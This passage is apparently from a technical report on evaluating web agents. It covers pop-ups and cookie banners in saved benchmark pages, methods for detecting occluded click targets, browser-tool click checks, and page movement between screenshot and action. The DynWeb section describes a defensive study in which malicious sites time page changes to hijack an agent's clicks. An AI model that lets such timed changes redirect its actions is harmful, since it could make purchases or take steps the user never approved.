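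The rule causes no problem if the saved pages are clean. If a worker closed a pop-up and the researchers later deleted that step, the page showing the pop-up should have been deleted too, and the next page should show the site without it.

The mismatch arises when a saved page shows a pop-up but the reference action is something else. Suppose a worker ignored a newsletter offer and clicked "Filter" beside it. The snapshot shows the offer, but only "Filter" counts as correct. An agent that closes the offer first, as a careful person might, fails the step. In a seven-step task, it can then score at most 86% on steps and 0 for the task.

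This error affects some agents more than others. An agent trained on Mind2Web may have learned to ignore pop-ups because the reference actions don't close them. *Web-CogReasoner* (2025) describes training a model to close artificial pop-ups. A model trained this way may do better than the Mind2Web agent on live sites but worse on these snapshots.

Deng and colleagues don't report how many saved pages still show a pop-up, and nobody seems to have published such a count for any set of saved web pages. The number of tasks that had unnecessary steps removed, 187, is a poor estimate because it includes tasks where the removed steps didn't involve pop-ups and leaves out pop-ups that workers ignored.

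The nearest measurement comes from phone apps. *PopSweeper* (2024) manually checked 72,218 saved screenshots and found 757, or about 1%, with a pop-up that blocked the app. If 1% of Mind2Web's pages had a visible pop-up, and these were spread at random, a task of average length (7.3 steps) would have about a 7% chance of containing at least one. The true figure could be quite different, since phone apps have fewer cookie banners and the count left out overlays that didn't block the app. Checking a random sample of Mind2Web's MHTML files for pop-ups would give a better estimate.

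### When the banner is the task

Some tasks are about the banner itself. Ramesh and colleagues included 24 tests of cookie settings on eight live websites. One, on the software site Docker, asks the agent to turn off performance and targeting cookies but leave functional cookies on. Removing the banner from such a page could make the task impossible.

The browser's starting state must be controlled as carefully as the page. An agent that finds the unwanted cookies already off should leave them alone, so a choice left over from an earlier run would change the correct answer. Ramesh and colleagues started every run from a new copy of the same browser profile, so each site began with its default settings, usually with all cookies on. They tested each model with the instruction alone and again with directions to the right settings.

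| Model | Solved without directions, out of 24 | Solved with directions, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-5 mini | 11 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2 | 2 |

These models all date from 2025. Each figure comes from one attempt per test, so differences of two or three tests may be chance. GPT-5 mini's drop looks too large to be chance, and may have happened because the directions sent it to a link at the bottom of the page when it could have used a banner that was already open.

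On the Docker task, GPT-5 mini chose the right settings but failed because it then opened and closed the cookie notice repeatedly until it ran out of steps. A program that read the stored choice at the end might have counted the same run as a success. Ramesh and colleagues instead used three language models to judge the whole run from its screenshots and actions. The models' majority verdict agreed with human labels on 95.5% of 200 runs. In one of the disagreements, the models failed to identify which colour of a cookie switch meant "on".

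A static snapshot can test whether an agent picks the right switch, but not whether it saves the change. A replay archive can test both if the recording includes the settings panel and the final click.

An agent's response to a banner is harder to score when the banner appears in the middle of another task. The sportswear site Puma shows a cookie banner that visitors must answer before they can use the site. Ramesh and colleagues found that Google's agent in Chrome accepted the cookies there while doing another task, but rejected them when directly asked to. If the user has stated no preference, either answer lets the agent continue, and a benchmark that accepts only one would be scoring whether the agent guessed correctly. Ramesh and colleagues propose that future tests give agents explicit privacy preferences and score how well they follow these separately from whether they complete the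 task.

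## Detecting when a target is covered

A cookie banner at the bottom of a page rarely affects an agent whose target, the element it is supposed to act on, is at the top. A banner that covers the target matters much more. Researchers call this occlusion. A short program can detect it, but the right program depends on how the agent sees the page and how it clicks.

### Four separate properties

People who call a button "visible" or "available" may mean any of four things, and each can be true while the next is false.

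| Property | Definition | Example in which the next property fails |
|---|---|---|
| Present in the DOM | The browser has a node for the element | A footer link is 3,000 pixels down the page, outside the window |
| Inside the window | The element's rectangle overlaps the part of the page on the screen | An open dialog completely hides a "Delete" button |
| Visible to the eye | Some of the element's own pixels reach the screen and stand out from their surroundings | A transparent layer lies over a link, so a person can see the link but can't click it |
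| Able to receive a click | The browser delivers a click on at least one point of the element to that element | (last property) |

An element can also receive clicks without being visible. web.dev's *Trust is good, observation is best* describes a fraud in which a website places a transparent advertisement over a cat video, so that people who try to play the video click the advertisement. Forms commonly use a harmless version, in which the site makes the browser's own checkbox transparent and draws a prettier one in the same place. The transparent checkbox still receives the click.

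Occlusion means that another element covers all or part of the target. A target can also be missing from the screen because its own style hides it or a collapsed menu cuts it off. Closing a banner wouldn't help in those cases, so an evaluator should record them separately.

Software tools also define "visible" differently. Playwright is a library that many web agents use to control a browser. According to Playwright's *Auto-waiting*, an element is visible if its rectangle isn't empty and its style doesn't include `visibility:hidden`, so a fully transparent button counts as visible. Cypress, a tool for testing websites, has used the browser's own visibility check since version 16. This check ignores whether another element covers the target, according to Cypress' *Interacting with Elements*. The browser feature Intersection Observer v2, described below, is much stricter.

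| Button | Playwright | Cypress 16 | Intersection Observer v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely behind a dialog | Visible | Visible | Not visible |
| Half covered by a banner | Visible | Visible | Not visible |
| Fully transparent | Visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| 99% opaque | Visible | Visible | Not visible |

A benchmark that reports "the target was visible" therefore needs to name the definition it used.

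### A partly covered button

Suppose the browser window is 1280 pixels wide and 720 high. A "Continue" button spans x = 540 to 740 and y = 640 to 680, measured from the top left corner, and a cookie banner covers the full width of the window from y = 655 to the bottom.

The button's centre is at x 640, y 660, under the banner, so a click there goes to the banner. But the top 15 of the button's 40 pixel rows are uncovered, so 37.5% of the button is visible and a click at y 648 reaches the button.

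When a banner covers the centre of a button but not all of it, a program that tests only the centre reports the button as covered, even though an agent that chooses its own coordinates can still click it. An evaluator who relies on this test might blame the banner for a failure that the agent could have avoided.

### Five ways to detect covering

#### Comparing rectangles

The evaluator lists the elements that the browser painted after the target, leaves out the target's own descendants, and calculates how much each one overlaps the target:

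overlap = max(0, min(R₁, R₂) − max(L₁, L₂)) × max(0, min(B₁, B₂) − max(T₁, T₂))

L, R, T and B are the left, right, top and bottom edges of the two rectangles. For the button and the banner, the overlap is 200 × 25 = 5,000 square pixels, so the banner covers 62.5% of the button's 8,000 square pixels. If several overlays cover the same part, the evaluator should count that part only once.

The painting order is the difficult part to determine. Web designers control it partly with a number called the z-index, but the browser compares these numbers only within a group of elements. An element with a z-index of 9999 inside a low-ranked group can be underneath an element with a z-index of 2 outside it. Taking the painting order from a DOM snapshot avoids this problem.

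The rectangle method can flag a target as covered when it is still visible and clickable, because many elements are empty boxes. A transparent container, for example, may stretch across half the page without hiding anything or blocking clicks.

#### A hit test at the centre

A hit test finds which element would receive a click at a given point. A script can run one with `elementFromPoint`, which returns the topmost element, or `elementsFromPoint`, which returns every element at that point, topmost first. Both work in all major browsers, according to Web Platform DX's *document.elementFromPoint() and document.elementsFromPoint()*.

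The program runs a hit test at the target's centre. If the test returns the target or one of its descendants, the centre is not covered. Descendants count, as they do in Mind2Web's scoring, because clicking a button's text or icon activates the button.

One hit test takes very little time and applies the browser's own rules about which elements accept clicks. But `elementFromPoint` returns nothing for a point outside the window, so a program that doesn't handle this case wrongly reports every button further down the page as covered.

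#### A hit test over a grid

Testing several points shows how much of the target can receive a click. The following pseudocode divides the part of the target inside the window into n × n cells and tests the middle of each:

```
function free_share(target, n):
    box = the part of target's rectangle inside the window
    if box is empty:
        return "outside the window"
    free = 0
    for row from 0 to n - 1:
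        for col from 0 to n - 1:
            x = box.left + (col + 0.5) * box.width / n
            y = box.top + (row + 0.5) * box.height / n
            hit = elementFromPoint(x, y)
            if hit is target or hit is a descendant of target:
                free = free + 1
    return free / (n * n)
```

With n = 3, the rows of points on the "Continue" button are at about y 647, 660 and 673. Only the first row is above the banner, so three of the nine points are free, or 33%. The result is 40% with n = 5 and exactly 37.5% with n = 8. When an overlay has a straight edge across the target, as here, the error is at most half a row, or 1/(2n).

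The grid can miss small overlays. In the 3 × 3 grid, the columns are 67 pixels apart, so a chat icon 50 pixels wide could cover part of the button without covering any of the test points. A finer grid solves this, and even 100 hit tests should take little time compared with one call to a language model.

The program should save the list of free points as well as the share, so that the evaluator can later check whether the agent clicked near a free point.

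#### Comparing screenshots

The hit test shows where clicks go, which can differ from what a person or a vision model sees. To measure visibility, the evaluator can compare the page with and without the overlay:

1. Take two screenshots without changing anything. Any difference between them comes from animations or videos.
2. Hide the overlay by setting its style to `visibility:hidden`. The browser then keeps its space on the page, whereas deleting the overlay could move the target.
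3. Take another screenshot and count the pixels that changed inside the target's rectangle.

On a high-resolution screen, the button may occupy 400 × 80 pixels of the screenshot, so the evaluator has to convert the coordinates first.

This method can count too few or too many pixels as covered. Where the banner and the button are the same shade of white, the pixels don't change, so the count is too low. A grey layer that dims the whole page changes every pixel, so the count is too high when the button underneath is still easy to read. The evaluator also has to know which element is the overlay, which the hit test can reveal. Hiding the banner during a trial would change the test, so it is safest to run these checks on a second copy of the page.

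#### The browser's visibility flag

Intersection Observer is a browser feature that notifies a script when an element enters or leaves the window. The first version measures how much of the element's rectangle is inside the window and ignores anything on top of it, so it reports 100% for the "Continue" button.

The second version adds a flag called `isVisible`, which a script turns on with the setting `trackVisibility`. The script must also set a delay of at least 100 milliseconds between notifications, because checking visibility takes a lot of computation. A true value guarantees that nothing covers the element and that no visual effect alters it. According to web.dev, the specification allows the browser to report false for an element that is uncovered and unaltered, but never true for one that is covered or altered.

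In practice, the browser sets the flag to false for even slight visual effects, such as an opacity of 0.99 or a grey filter too weak to notice. The flag is also false whether a button has one covered corner or is completely hidden. An evaluator can therefore use a true value to confirm that a target was in plain view, but needs another test when the value is false.

The flag works in Chrome and Edge but not in Firefox or Safari, according to Web Platform DX's *Intersection observer visibility tracking*. MDN's *IntersectionObserver* marks it as experimental. The published draft standard, W3C's *Intersection Observer* (2023), doesn't include the flag and does not aim to provide pixel-accurate information.

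### What browser-control tools check

Most agents that choose an element rather than a point leave the click to a tool. The tool usually runs its own hit test first, so whether the agent can click a partly covered button depends on that test's rule.

#### WebDriver

WebDriver is the standard protocol for controlling a browser from another program, and Selenium uses it. The current standard is a 2018 Recommendation by W3C, the consortium that sets many of the web's technical standards. When a program asks it to click an element, the browser follows these steps:

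1. If the element isn't in view, scroll the page until it is at the bottom of the window.
2. If it still isn't in view, return the error "element not interactable".
3. Take the element's first rectangle, cut off any part outside the window, and find the centre of the rest. The standard calls this the in-view center point.
4. List the elements at that point, from top to bottom. If the first is neither the target nor one of its descendants, return the error "element click intercepted".
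5. Otherwise, move the mouse to the point and click.

A target under a banner still counts as "in view", because it only has to appear somewhere in the list. The "Continue" button therefore passes the first two steps and fails the fourth.

Mozilla's developers added the exception for descendants to the specification after finding that the original rule treated lists where the user can select several options as covered. The browser draws each option separately, so the hit test at the list's centre found an option instead of the list.

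A link that wraps onto a second line has two rectangles, and WebDriver tests only the first. If a link contains a paragraph, the first rectangle can have no size, and the click fails even though nothing covers the link. The working group's July 2026 minutes (W3C, *WebDriver*, 2026) record a proposal to fix this. In the same meeting, a participant pointed out that the centre is sometimes the wrong place to click.

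W3C published a newer working draft of the standard in May 2026. Two browsers that follow the draft, Ladybird (code copied on remotebranch.eu) and Servo, calculate the centre in the same way but round it down to a whole pixel. The rounding could matter only for a target whose centre is right on the edge of an overlay.

#### Playwright and Cypress

Playwright's "receives events" check tests whether the target element would receive a click at the click point, which is the element's centre unless the program specifies another. If another element would receive the click, Playwright repeats the check until a time limit, then reports a timeout. If a program sets the click point 8 pixels below the top of the "Continue" button, the check passes because nothing covers the button at y 648.

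Cypress always tests the target's centre and accepts descendants of the target. Before every action, it also scrolls the target, by default to the top of the window, even if the target is already on the screen. If a fixed header then covers the target, Cypress scrolls further until the target is uncovered.

| | WebDriver | Playwright | Cypress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point tested | Centre of the first rectangle's visible part | The point it will click | Centre |
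| Scrolling before the click | Only if needed, to the bottom of the window | Brings the target into view | Always, to the top of the window by default |
| If something covers the point | Returns an error at once | Retries until the time limit | Scrolls further and retries until the time limit |
| "Continue" button on a page that can't scroll | "Element click intercepted" | Timeout | Error |

If the page can scroll far enough, Cypress scrolls the button out from under the banner and the click succeeds, while WebDriver leaves the button where it is and returns an error. Two agents that make the same decision on the same page can therefore get different results if they use different tools.

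Results can also depend on how long a tool waits. If a banner disappears by itself after three seconds, Playwright may click successfully when WebDriver may already have failed. The notes of Selenium's *TLC Meeting* (2026) describe plans to check that an element is ready before acting on it, which could reduce this difference. A benchmark should therefore record the tool's version as well as the browser's.

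### Hard cases

The methods disagree in some common situations. "Covered" in this table means that the method reports a problem.

| Situation | Where a real click goes | Rectangles | Hit test | Screenshots | `isVisible` flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent layer over the target | The layer | Covered | Covered | Free | Free |
| Watermark that lets clicks through | The target | Covered | Free | Covered | Covered |
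| Label over its own checkbox | The label, which ticks the box | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Empty corner of a round chat icon over a link | The link | Covered | Free | Free | Covered |

#### Transparent layers and layers that let clicks through

A transparent layer may remain after someone deletes a cookie banner from a saved page. The screenshot looks normal, so neither a person nor a vision model will notice the layer. The visibility flag doesn't detect it either. In a browser test hosted on the code-search site Searchfox, a completely transparent element over the target should not change the flag. Only the rectangles and the hit test reveal the layer, and the hit test is more reliable because it ignores transparent layers that don't take clicks.

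Some layers have the style `pointer-events:none`, which makes the browser pass clicks to whatever is underneath. Designers use it for watermarks and decorative effects. Hit tests skip these layers, as a test on Searchfox confirms. This correctly identifies a button underneath as clickable, but a thick watermark can still make the button unreadable.

If the target itself has this style, the hit test returns an element behind it, often its own container. Sample code by Cypress checks the target's style before reporting it as covered. Such a target isn't covered but can't receive a click, so the evaluator should label it separately.

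#### Labels and elements inside buttons

When a label lies over its checkbox, a hit test at the checkbox's centre returns the label. The label isn't a descendant of the checkbox, so the pseudocode above reports the checkbox as covered, although a click would tick it. To fix this, the check can also count the point as free if the hit element is inside a label that belongs to the target. The same condition helps with text fields whose label sits inside the empty field.

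The opposite mistake, treating a visible target as covered, can occur when the chosen target is too small. In one Mozilla report, Firefox's list of elements at a point included a button but left out the visible text inside it, so a test for the text failed. To avoid this, the evaluator should test the nearest clickable element around the text.

#### Iframes and shadow DOM

A target inside an iframe needs two hit tests, because the iframe has its own document and coordinates. Suppose an iframe without a border starts at x 300, y 200 in the main page, and the target's centre is at x 50, y 40 inside it. The first test, run inside the iframe at x 50, y 40, should return the target. The second, run in the main page at x 350, y 240, should return the iframe.

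The first test alone misses a banner in the main page, because the iframe's document doesn't contain it, and the second alone misses a pop-up inside the iframe. Scripts usually can't access the contents of an iframe from another website, but browser-control tools can run a test in each document. The visibility flag also works in these iframes, which web.dev gives as a main reason it exists.

Shadow DOM causes a similar problem. A hit test in the main document returns the whole component, not the button inside it. The program has to repeat the test inside the component until it reaches the innermost element. It also has to recognize descendants across component boundaries, as the Ladybird code does. Otherwise, it may report every button in a component as covered.

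#### Rounded corners

A rounded element doesn't fill the corners of its rectangle. A round chat icon, for example, leaves about 21% of its square empty. A link under one of those corners is visible and works normally, but the rectangle method counts it as covered. The visibility flag may do the same, because browsers simplify shapes to rectangles to save time. Hit tests avoid this error because they use the rounded shape.

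A rounded target causes the reverse problem if the grid includes the exact corners of its bounding box, where a click would miss the button even without an overlay. Testing the middle of each cell mostly avoids this. Even if the "Continue" button's corners were rounded as far as possible, all nine points of the 3 × 3 grid would still be on it.

#### Sticky headers and banners after scrolling

Some headers and banners stay in place while the page scrolls underneath, so they can cover a target that was previously uncovered. The tool's own scrolling may cause this. If the "Continue" button starts below the window, WebDriver scrolls until the button is at the bottom of the window, between y 680 and 720. The banner covers everything below y 655, so it hides the button completely and the click fails.

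Many cookie banners are strips along the bottom of the window, so this may be a common problem for agents that use WebDriver. Scrolling a little further would solve it, and an agent could do this itself if its scaffold passes on the error message and offers a scroll action.

The hit test has to run after any scrolling and immediately before the click. A result from when the page loaded is weak evidence of whether the target is covered 20 seconds later, and the target itself may have moved by then.

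#### Agents that bypass the pointer

Some agents never use the mouse. A program can change a field's text or send a click event directly to an element, even when something covers the target. Playwright's *Actions* describes sending such events as a way to simulate a click when the developer doesn't need realistic conditions.

Ordinary actions can bypass the pointer too. Playwright runs the hit test before a click, a hover or a drag, but not before it fills in a text field, chooses from a drop-down list or presses a key. An agent could therefore fill in a search box under a dialog and press Enter without detecting the dialog. If it clicked the search button instead, the click would time out.

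Developers can also switch the checks off with an option called `force`. In Playwright, a forced click still uses the mouse, so the overlay receives it. The run may then record a successful click on "Continue" when the click landed on the banner. Cypress instead sends the event to the target even if something covers it.

An agent that bypasses the pointer can complete steps that a person couldn't. This is acceptable if the benchmark measures whether the agent finished the task, but it would be misleading in a comparison with an agent that uses the mouse. The log should record how the agent performed each action.

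### Which test suits which agent

| How the agent acts | Suitable test | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks coordinates that it chose from a screenshot | Hit test at the exact point, and a grid over the target | Whether this click reached the target, and whether any click could have |
| Chooses an element, and a tool clicks it | Hit test at the tool's own click point, after the tool has scrolled | Whether the tool could click the target |
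| Presses keys | Check which element has the focus | Where the keystrokes go, regardless of overlays |
| Sends events or changes fields directly | Check that the element exists and isn't disabled | Whether the action could work, regardless of overlays |
| Chooses a point on a saved screenshot | Rectangles and painting order from the DOM snapshot | Whether something covered the target at capture |

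For most live tests and replay archives, a good routine is to save a hit-test result before every click and run the grid on the target whenever the agent fails a step. The evaluator can then see whether an overlay blocked the target before deciding how to treat the trial.

These tests concern the action, but an agent that relies on screenshots also has to find the target, so the evaluator should check what was visible. If the word "Continue" is 16 pixels high and centred on the button, it spans y 652 to 668, and only its top 3 pixels show above the banner. The agent sees a nearly blank coloured strip and has little reason to click it, although a click there would work. An agent that reads the DOM still finds the word and can ask its tool to click the button, but the tool will then attempt the click at the button's covered centre.

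## Detecting when the page moves

An agent can miss a button even when nothing covers it, if the page moves between the screenshot and the click. For example, a banner that opens above the page's content pushes the buttons below it down. An agent that chose where to click before the banner opened then clicks whatever is now at that point.

### What moves a page after it seems loaded

web.dev's *Cumulative Layout Shift (CLS)*, a guide for site owners, describes several common causes:

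- **Images and videos.** If the HTML doesn't give an image's size, the browser reserves no space for it and pushes the text below it down when it arrives.
- **Fonts.** The browser may draw text in a substitute font at first, and the lines can wrap differently when the site's own font arrives.
- **Advertisements and widgets.** Many come from other companies and change size after loading.

Banners that take up space in the page, rather than lying on top of it, have the same effect. Animations and rotating product displays (carousels) move elements by design, sometimes for as long as the page is open. Saved pages without scripts move less, but style sheets can still animate elements in them.

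According to web.dev, developers often have a site's images in their browser cache already, so the images appear at once and the page doesn't shift. A benchmark builder who checks a page repeatedly in one browser profile may likewise never see a shift that every agent with a fresh profile encounters.

### Seconds between looking and clicking

A person usually notices when a button jumps, but many agents take one screenshot and then reason for several seconds without taking another. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use. The gap between screenshot and action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

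Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, tested how such a gap affects clicks. Their test page has a form with a "Continue" button. Two seconds after the page appears, while the model Qwen3.8-27B is still reasoning, a banner opens above the button and pushes it down. Clicks at the point the model had chosen missed the button in all 100 trials. In another 100 trials, software moved the click point to the button's latest position without calling the model again, and every click hit. The model had chosen the right button, so the old coordinates caused the failures.

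### The layout shift score

Browsers based on Chromium can already measure movement. WICG's *Layout Instability API*, a draft by a group that develops new browser features, defines a score for each frame, meaning each time the browser redraws the page:

layout shift score = impact fraction × distance fraction

The impact fraction is the share of the window's area that the moved elements occupy, counting both their old and new positions. The distance fraction is the furthest any of them moved, horizontally or vertically, divided by the window's width or height, whichever is larger. Chrome ignores movements of less than 3 pixels.

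Cumulative layout shift combines these scores. The browser groups shifts that are less than one second apart into bursts of up to five seconds, adds up the scores in each burst, and takes the highest total. According to web.dev, 0.1 or less is good and more than 0.25 is poor. WICG's sample code instead adds up all shifts since the page opened, so anyone who reports this measure for a benchmark should state which method they used.

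### A good score and a missed button

Suppose a page's content fills a browser window 1280 pixels wide and 720 high. The target is a button between y = 300 and y = 340, and the agent decides to click its centre, at y = 320. While the agent is reasoning, a banner 90 pixels high opens at the top and pushes everything down.

All the content moved, so the impact fraction is 1.0. The distance fraction is 90/1280, or about 0.07, so the score is also about 0.07, within the "good" band. But the button is now between y 390 and y 430, and the agent's click lands 70 pixels above it. If a benchmark excluded only trials with a score above 0.1, it would keep this one and count the miss as the agent's mistake. When all the content moves, a single shift must exceed 128 pixels to cross that limit.

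The score can also be high when the target hasn't moved. Suppose the target is a search box in the top 100 pixels of the window, and an advertisement 400 pixels high pushes down everything below that strip. The impact fraction is 620/720 and the distance fraction is 400/1280, so the score is 0.27, which is rated "poor". A click on the search box still works because the box hasn't moved.

| What happens before the click | Score for the shift | Does the click reach the target? |
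|---|---|---|
| A 90-pixel banner pushes everything down | 0.07 | No |
| A 400-pixel advertisement pushes down only the content below the target | 0.27 | Yes |
| A dialog opens over the target without moving anything | 0 | No |
| The target slides 90 pixels sideways through a CSS transform | 0 | No |

A CSS transform moves an element's image on the screen without changing the layout around it. The score excludes this movement so that site owners can use smooth animations without a penalty.

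Slow movement can also go undetected. By the draft's definition, a banner that pushes the page down by 2 pixels per frame never reaches Chrome's 3-pixel threshold. At 60 frames per second, it would move the button 90 pixels in 0.75 seconds and still score zero. The main page's record also leaves out shifts inside iframes, so it can't show when a target in an embedded booking form moves.

WICG advises against using the score to detect layout changes, because the browser may deliver the reports late and ignore small shifts. The reports can still help explain a failure, because each lists up to five of the elements that moved, with their old and new rectangles. They don't identify the banner or image that pushed those elements.

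### Shifts after the agent's own click

Each report also has a flag that is true if the shift came less than 500 milliseconds after user input, such as pressing a key or a mouse button. Scrolling and moving the mouse don't count. Cumulative layout shift leaves out flagged shifts, because people expect a page to move when they open a menu.

Cumulative layout shift can miss movement that matters to an agent. Suppose an agent plans two clicks from one screenshot, one to close a banner at the top of the page and one on "Continue". Closing the banner immediately moves the page up 90 pixels, so the second click misses. Cumulative layout shift stays at zero because it excludes movement that happens just after a click.

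The flag depends only on time, so it can also be false for a shift that the agent caused. If the agent applies a filter and the new results take 800 milliseconds to load, the resulting shift counts as unexpected. An evaluator should therefore save all shifts, flagged or not, with the times of the agent's actions.

### Checking the target itself

A more direct test compares the target at the moment of the screenshot with the target just before the click:

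1. Save the target's rectangle, role, text and link address together with the screenshot.
2. When the agent has chosen a point, save the point.
3. Immediately before the click, read the rectangle again and run a hit test at the chosen point.
4. Save both results and their times.

The evaluator often can't know in advance which element the agent will choose. A DOM snapshot taken with each screenshot solves this, because it records every element's rectangle.

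| Target's rectangle | Element at the chosen point | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The target | Nothing interfered with this click |
| Unchanged | Another element | An overlay has covered the target |
| Moved | The target | The target moved, but the click still works |
| Moved | Another element | The movement made the click miss |
| Gone | Another element or nothing | The page removed or replaced the target |

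Whether a click still hits its target after the page moves depends on the target's size as well as target displacement, the distance between the old and new positions. If a search result 200 pixels high moves down by 90 pixels, a click at its old centre still lands 10 pixels inside its top edge. If a button 40 pixels high moves by the same amount, a click at its old centre misses it.

Scripts also replace elements with copies. In an example from Playwright, a sign-up page replaces a disabled button with an enabled one after checking the user name. A test that compares only DOM nodes would report that the target is gone, so it should also compare the saved role, text and link address.

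Checking for changes only around the target avoids many false alarms. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, ran the model MiMo-V2.6-Flash on 100 OSWorld tasks. The screen changed noticeably between the screenshot and the action in 17.4% of steps, but among actions with a target, the area around the target changed in only 1.2%. Dropping every trial in which the screen changed would therefore discard many clicks that the change hadn't affected.

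### What waiting rules miss

Many test set-ups try to avoid the problem by waiting until the page is still. The common rules wait for different things:

| Method | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Playwright's "stable" check | Waits until the target has the same rectangle in two consecutive frames | Movement between the screenshot and the check |
| Fixed wait | Waits a set number of seconds | Anything that happens later |
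| Network idle | Waits until there have been no connections for 500 milliseconds | Timers and animations that need no new data |
| Frozen animation | Stops movement on the page | Late images and data, unless the method blocks them too |

#### Playwright's "stable" check

Playwright's stability check compares a button's position in two consecutive frames, which are about 17 milliseconds apart on an ordinary screen. If a banner pushes the button down two seconds into the agent's reasoning and the agent clicks four seconds later, the button has already stopped moving and passes the check. An agent that selected the button as an element still succeeds, because Playwright looks up its new position. If an agent sends only coordinates, Playwright can't check or locate the button, because coordinates don't identify an element.

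Like the hit test, this check doesn't run before Playwright fills in a field or presses a key. It may also miss an animation. A bug report copied in Lightrun's *microsoft playwright bug click misses target due to animation* describes a missed click in version 1.22.1, from 2022. The report's workaround waits for the element's animations to finish and then compares its position every 15 milliseconds.

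#### Fixed waits and network idle

*cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of computer-use agents, found that two test environments, OSWorld and Gym-Anything, wait two seconds after every action. This wait accounted for most of the delay that the environments themselves added. Su and colleagues found waits of between 0 and 10 seconds in OSWorld's official agent scripts, so two agents on the same benchmark may see the page at different stages of loading.

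No single wait time suits every action. In Su and colleagues' runs, the screen took a median of 1.22 seconds to settle, but in 1% of cases it took at least 15.8 seconds. In 9.6% of steps, agents in the standard set-up acted on a screenshot taken while the screen was still moving.

Grafana, which makes the browser-testing tool k6, discourages network-idle waits because they may never end, and the code checker Biome flags them as unreliable in its rule *noPlaywrightNetworkidle*. They can also end before a timed banner appears. If the banner's script has already loaded, the network may be idle after one second and the banner may open after two.

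A still screen does not always mean that the page is ready, because loading can pause. Su and colleagues trained a small model to judge from recent screenshots whether a screen had finished changing, and to interrupt the agent if something important changed later. This cut the share of steps based on a moving screen from 9.6% to 2.6%. In a benchmark, every agent would need the same waiting software, or the software would become another difference between them.

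#### Frozen animation

Another tool, WebdriverIO, has a stability check, but the check's manual page, *isStable*, recommends disabling animations instead. Disabling them takes several methods. Playwright can pause timers in scripts, but style-sheet animations, GIFs and videos each need something else, according to *Handling Animations and Loading Artifacts in Visual Testing* by Applitools, which sells a service for this purpose.

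Freezing can also stop a carousel before it shows the target, or pause a timer that the page needs to finish loading. It works best after the page has loaded, just before the screenshot.

If the page stays frozen while the agent reasons, the test doesn't measure whether the agent is fast enough. In another of Chen and Wang's tests, the agent had to click a notification that disappeared after four seconds. Qwen3.8-27B took 5.3 seconds, so it failed every trial on the live page, but it succeeded in every trial when the page was frozen. The frozen version is fair for testing whether an agent can find the right button, but its score shouldn't be presented as a success rate on live pages.

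### DynWeb: pages that change while the agent thinks

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, treat these changes as a security problem, because a malicious site could time a change to redirect an agent's click. They built DynWeb, a benchmark with nine artificial pages that change on a fixed schedule, and added five cases on real websites. Each case has a simple instruction and a rule for judging the result. In one, the agent has to open an article, but a subscription pop-up covers the link after the agent looks at the page. The agent fails if it ends up on the subscription page.

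They tested ten open-source agents, including Browser-Use, Agent-S and UI-TARS-desktop.

| What changes | Artificial pages | Real websites | Agents that failed every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interface, such as a pop-up, a carousel or a late advertisement | 3 | 2 | 7 of 10 |
| The data, such as a price or the number of items left | 4 | 3 | 10 of 10 |
| Whether a code or CAPTCHA is still valid | 2 | 0 | 10 of 10 |

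The other three agents, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed all five interface cases. They act on page elements, so a click either reaches the intended element or fails because the element has gone. Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks coordinates, and it failed all five. How an agent clicks therefore seems to matter more here than how it reads the page.

Acting on elements didn't help when the data changed. In one case, the agent is allowed to buy a ticket only if it costs $600 or less. The price rises from $500 to $700 while the agent is reasoning, but the "Buy" button stays in the same place. Checking the button's position wouldn't catch this either, so the evaluator has to save the price as well.

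Jiang and colleagues timed the artificial changes to fall between observation and action, so these failure rates don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. Some of the real cases are also very hard to pass. In one, the agent must report Apple's current share price from a page that updates every few seconds, while a single reasoning step typically takes 5 to 15 seconds.

#### Checking the page again before acting

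Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one agent, OpenAI's openai-cua-sample-app, which had failed all 14 cases. While the agent reasons, the browser records changes to the DOM and to the sizes of visible elements. If it has recorded any by the time the agent is ready to act, the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

They ran each case ten times and counted it as a failure if the agent took a wrong action even once. The agent failed every case without the check, even when told to be careful about page updates, and failed none with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

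The page can still change in the 0.13 seconds between the check and the action. Jiang and colleagues tried to make the page change during this gap. They succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials when the page changed at 13 seconds, and in 3 of 1,000 when it changed at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds.

The zero failure rate means that the agent took no wrong actions, but it doesn't measure whether the agent completed its tasks. An agent that cancelled every purchase would also have a zero failure rate, because it would never buy at the wrong price. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, also set off the check. On a page that updates every few seconds, the check could stop a slow agent from ever acting. It could also miss an element moved by a CSS transform, because the element's size stays the same and the DOM may not change either.

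#### Starting again or correcting the click

After a cancelled action, the agent can look at the page again and make a new decision, but this takes several more seconds. Chen and Wang compared making a new decision with correcting only the click point, using a balloon that moved across the screen. Each figure is the number of hits in 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B.

| Balloon's movement | Original click | New decision | Corrected click |
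|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One jump of 96 pixels | 0 | 99 | 100 |

At 2 pixels per second, the original click still landed on the balloon, but making a new decision added enough delay that every click missed. A new decision worked well after a single jump, which is closer to what happens when a banner opens and stays in place. Correcting the click took about a millisecond, but Chen and Wang had to write a separate correction for each kind of task. Correcting the click also can't help when the right action has changed, such as when the ticket price rises above the limit.

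## When a trial may be left out of the score

If a banner covers the target, or the page moves before the click, an evaluator can count the trial as a failure, run it again or leave it out of the score. This choice can change which agent scores highest, and an evaluator who makes it after seeing the results may favour one agent without meaning to.

### The argument for exclusion

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

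1. The score should measure one ability, such as choosing the right element for an instruction.
2. In some trials, a fault in the test page decided the result, however good the agent was.
3. The evaluator can identify those trials without looking at how any agent behaved.
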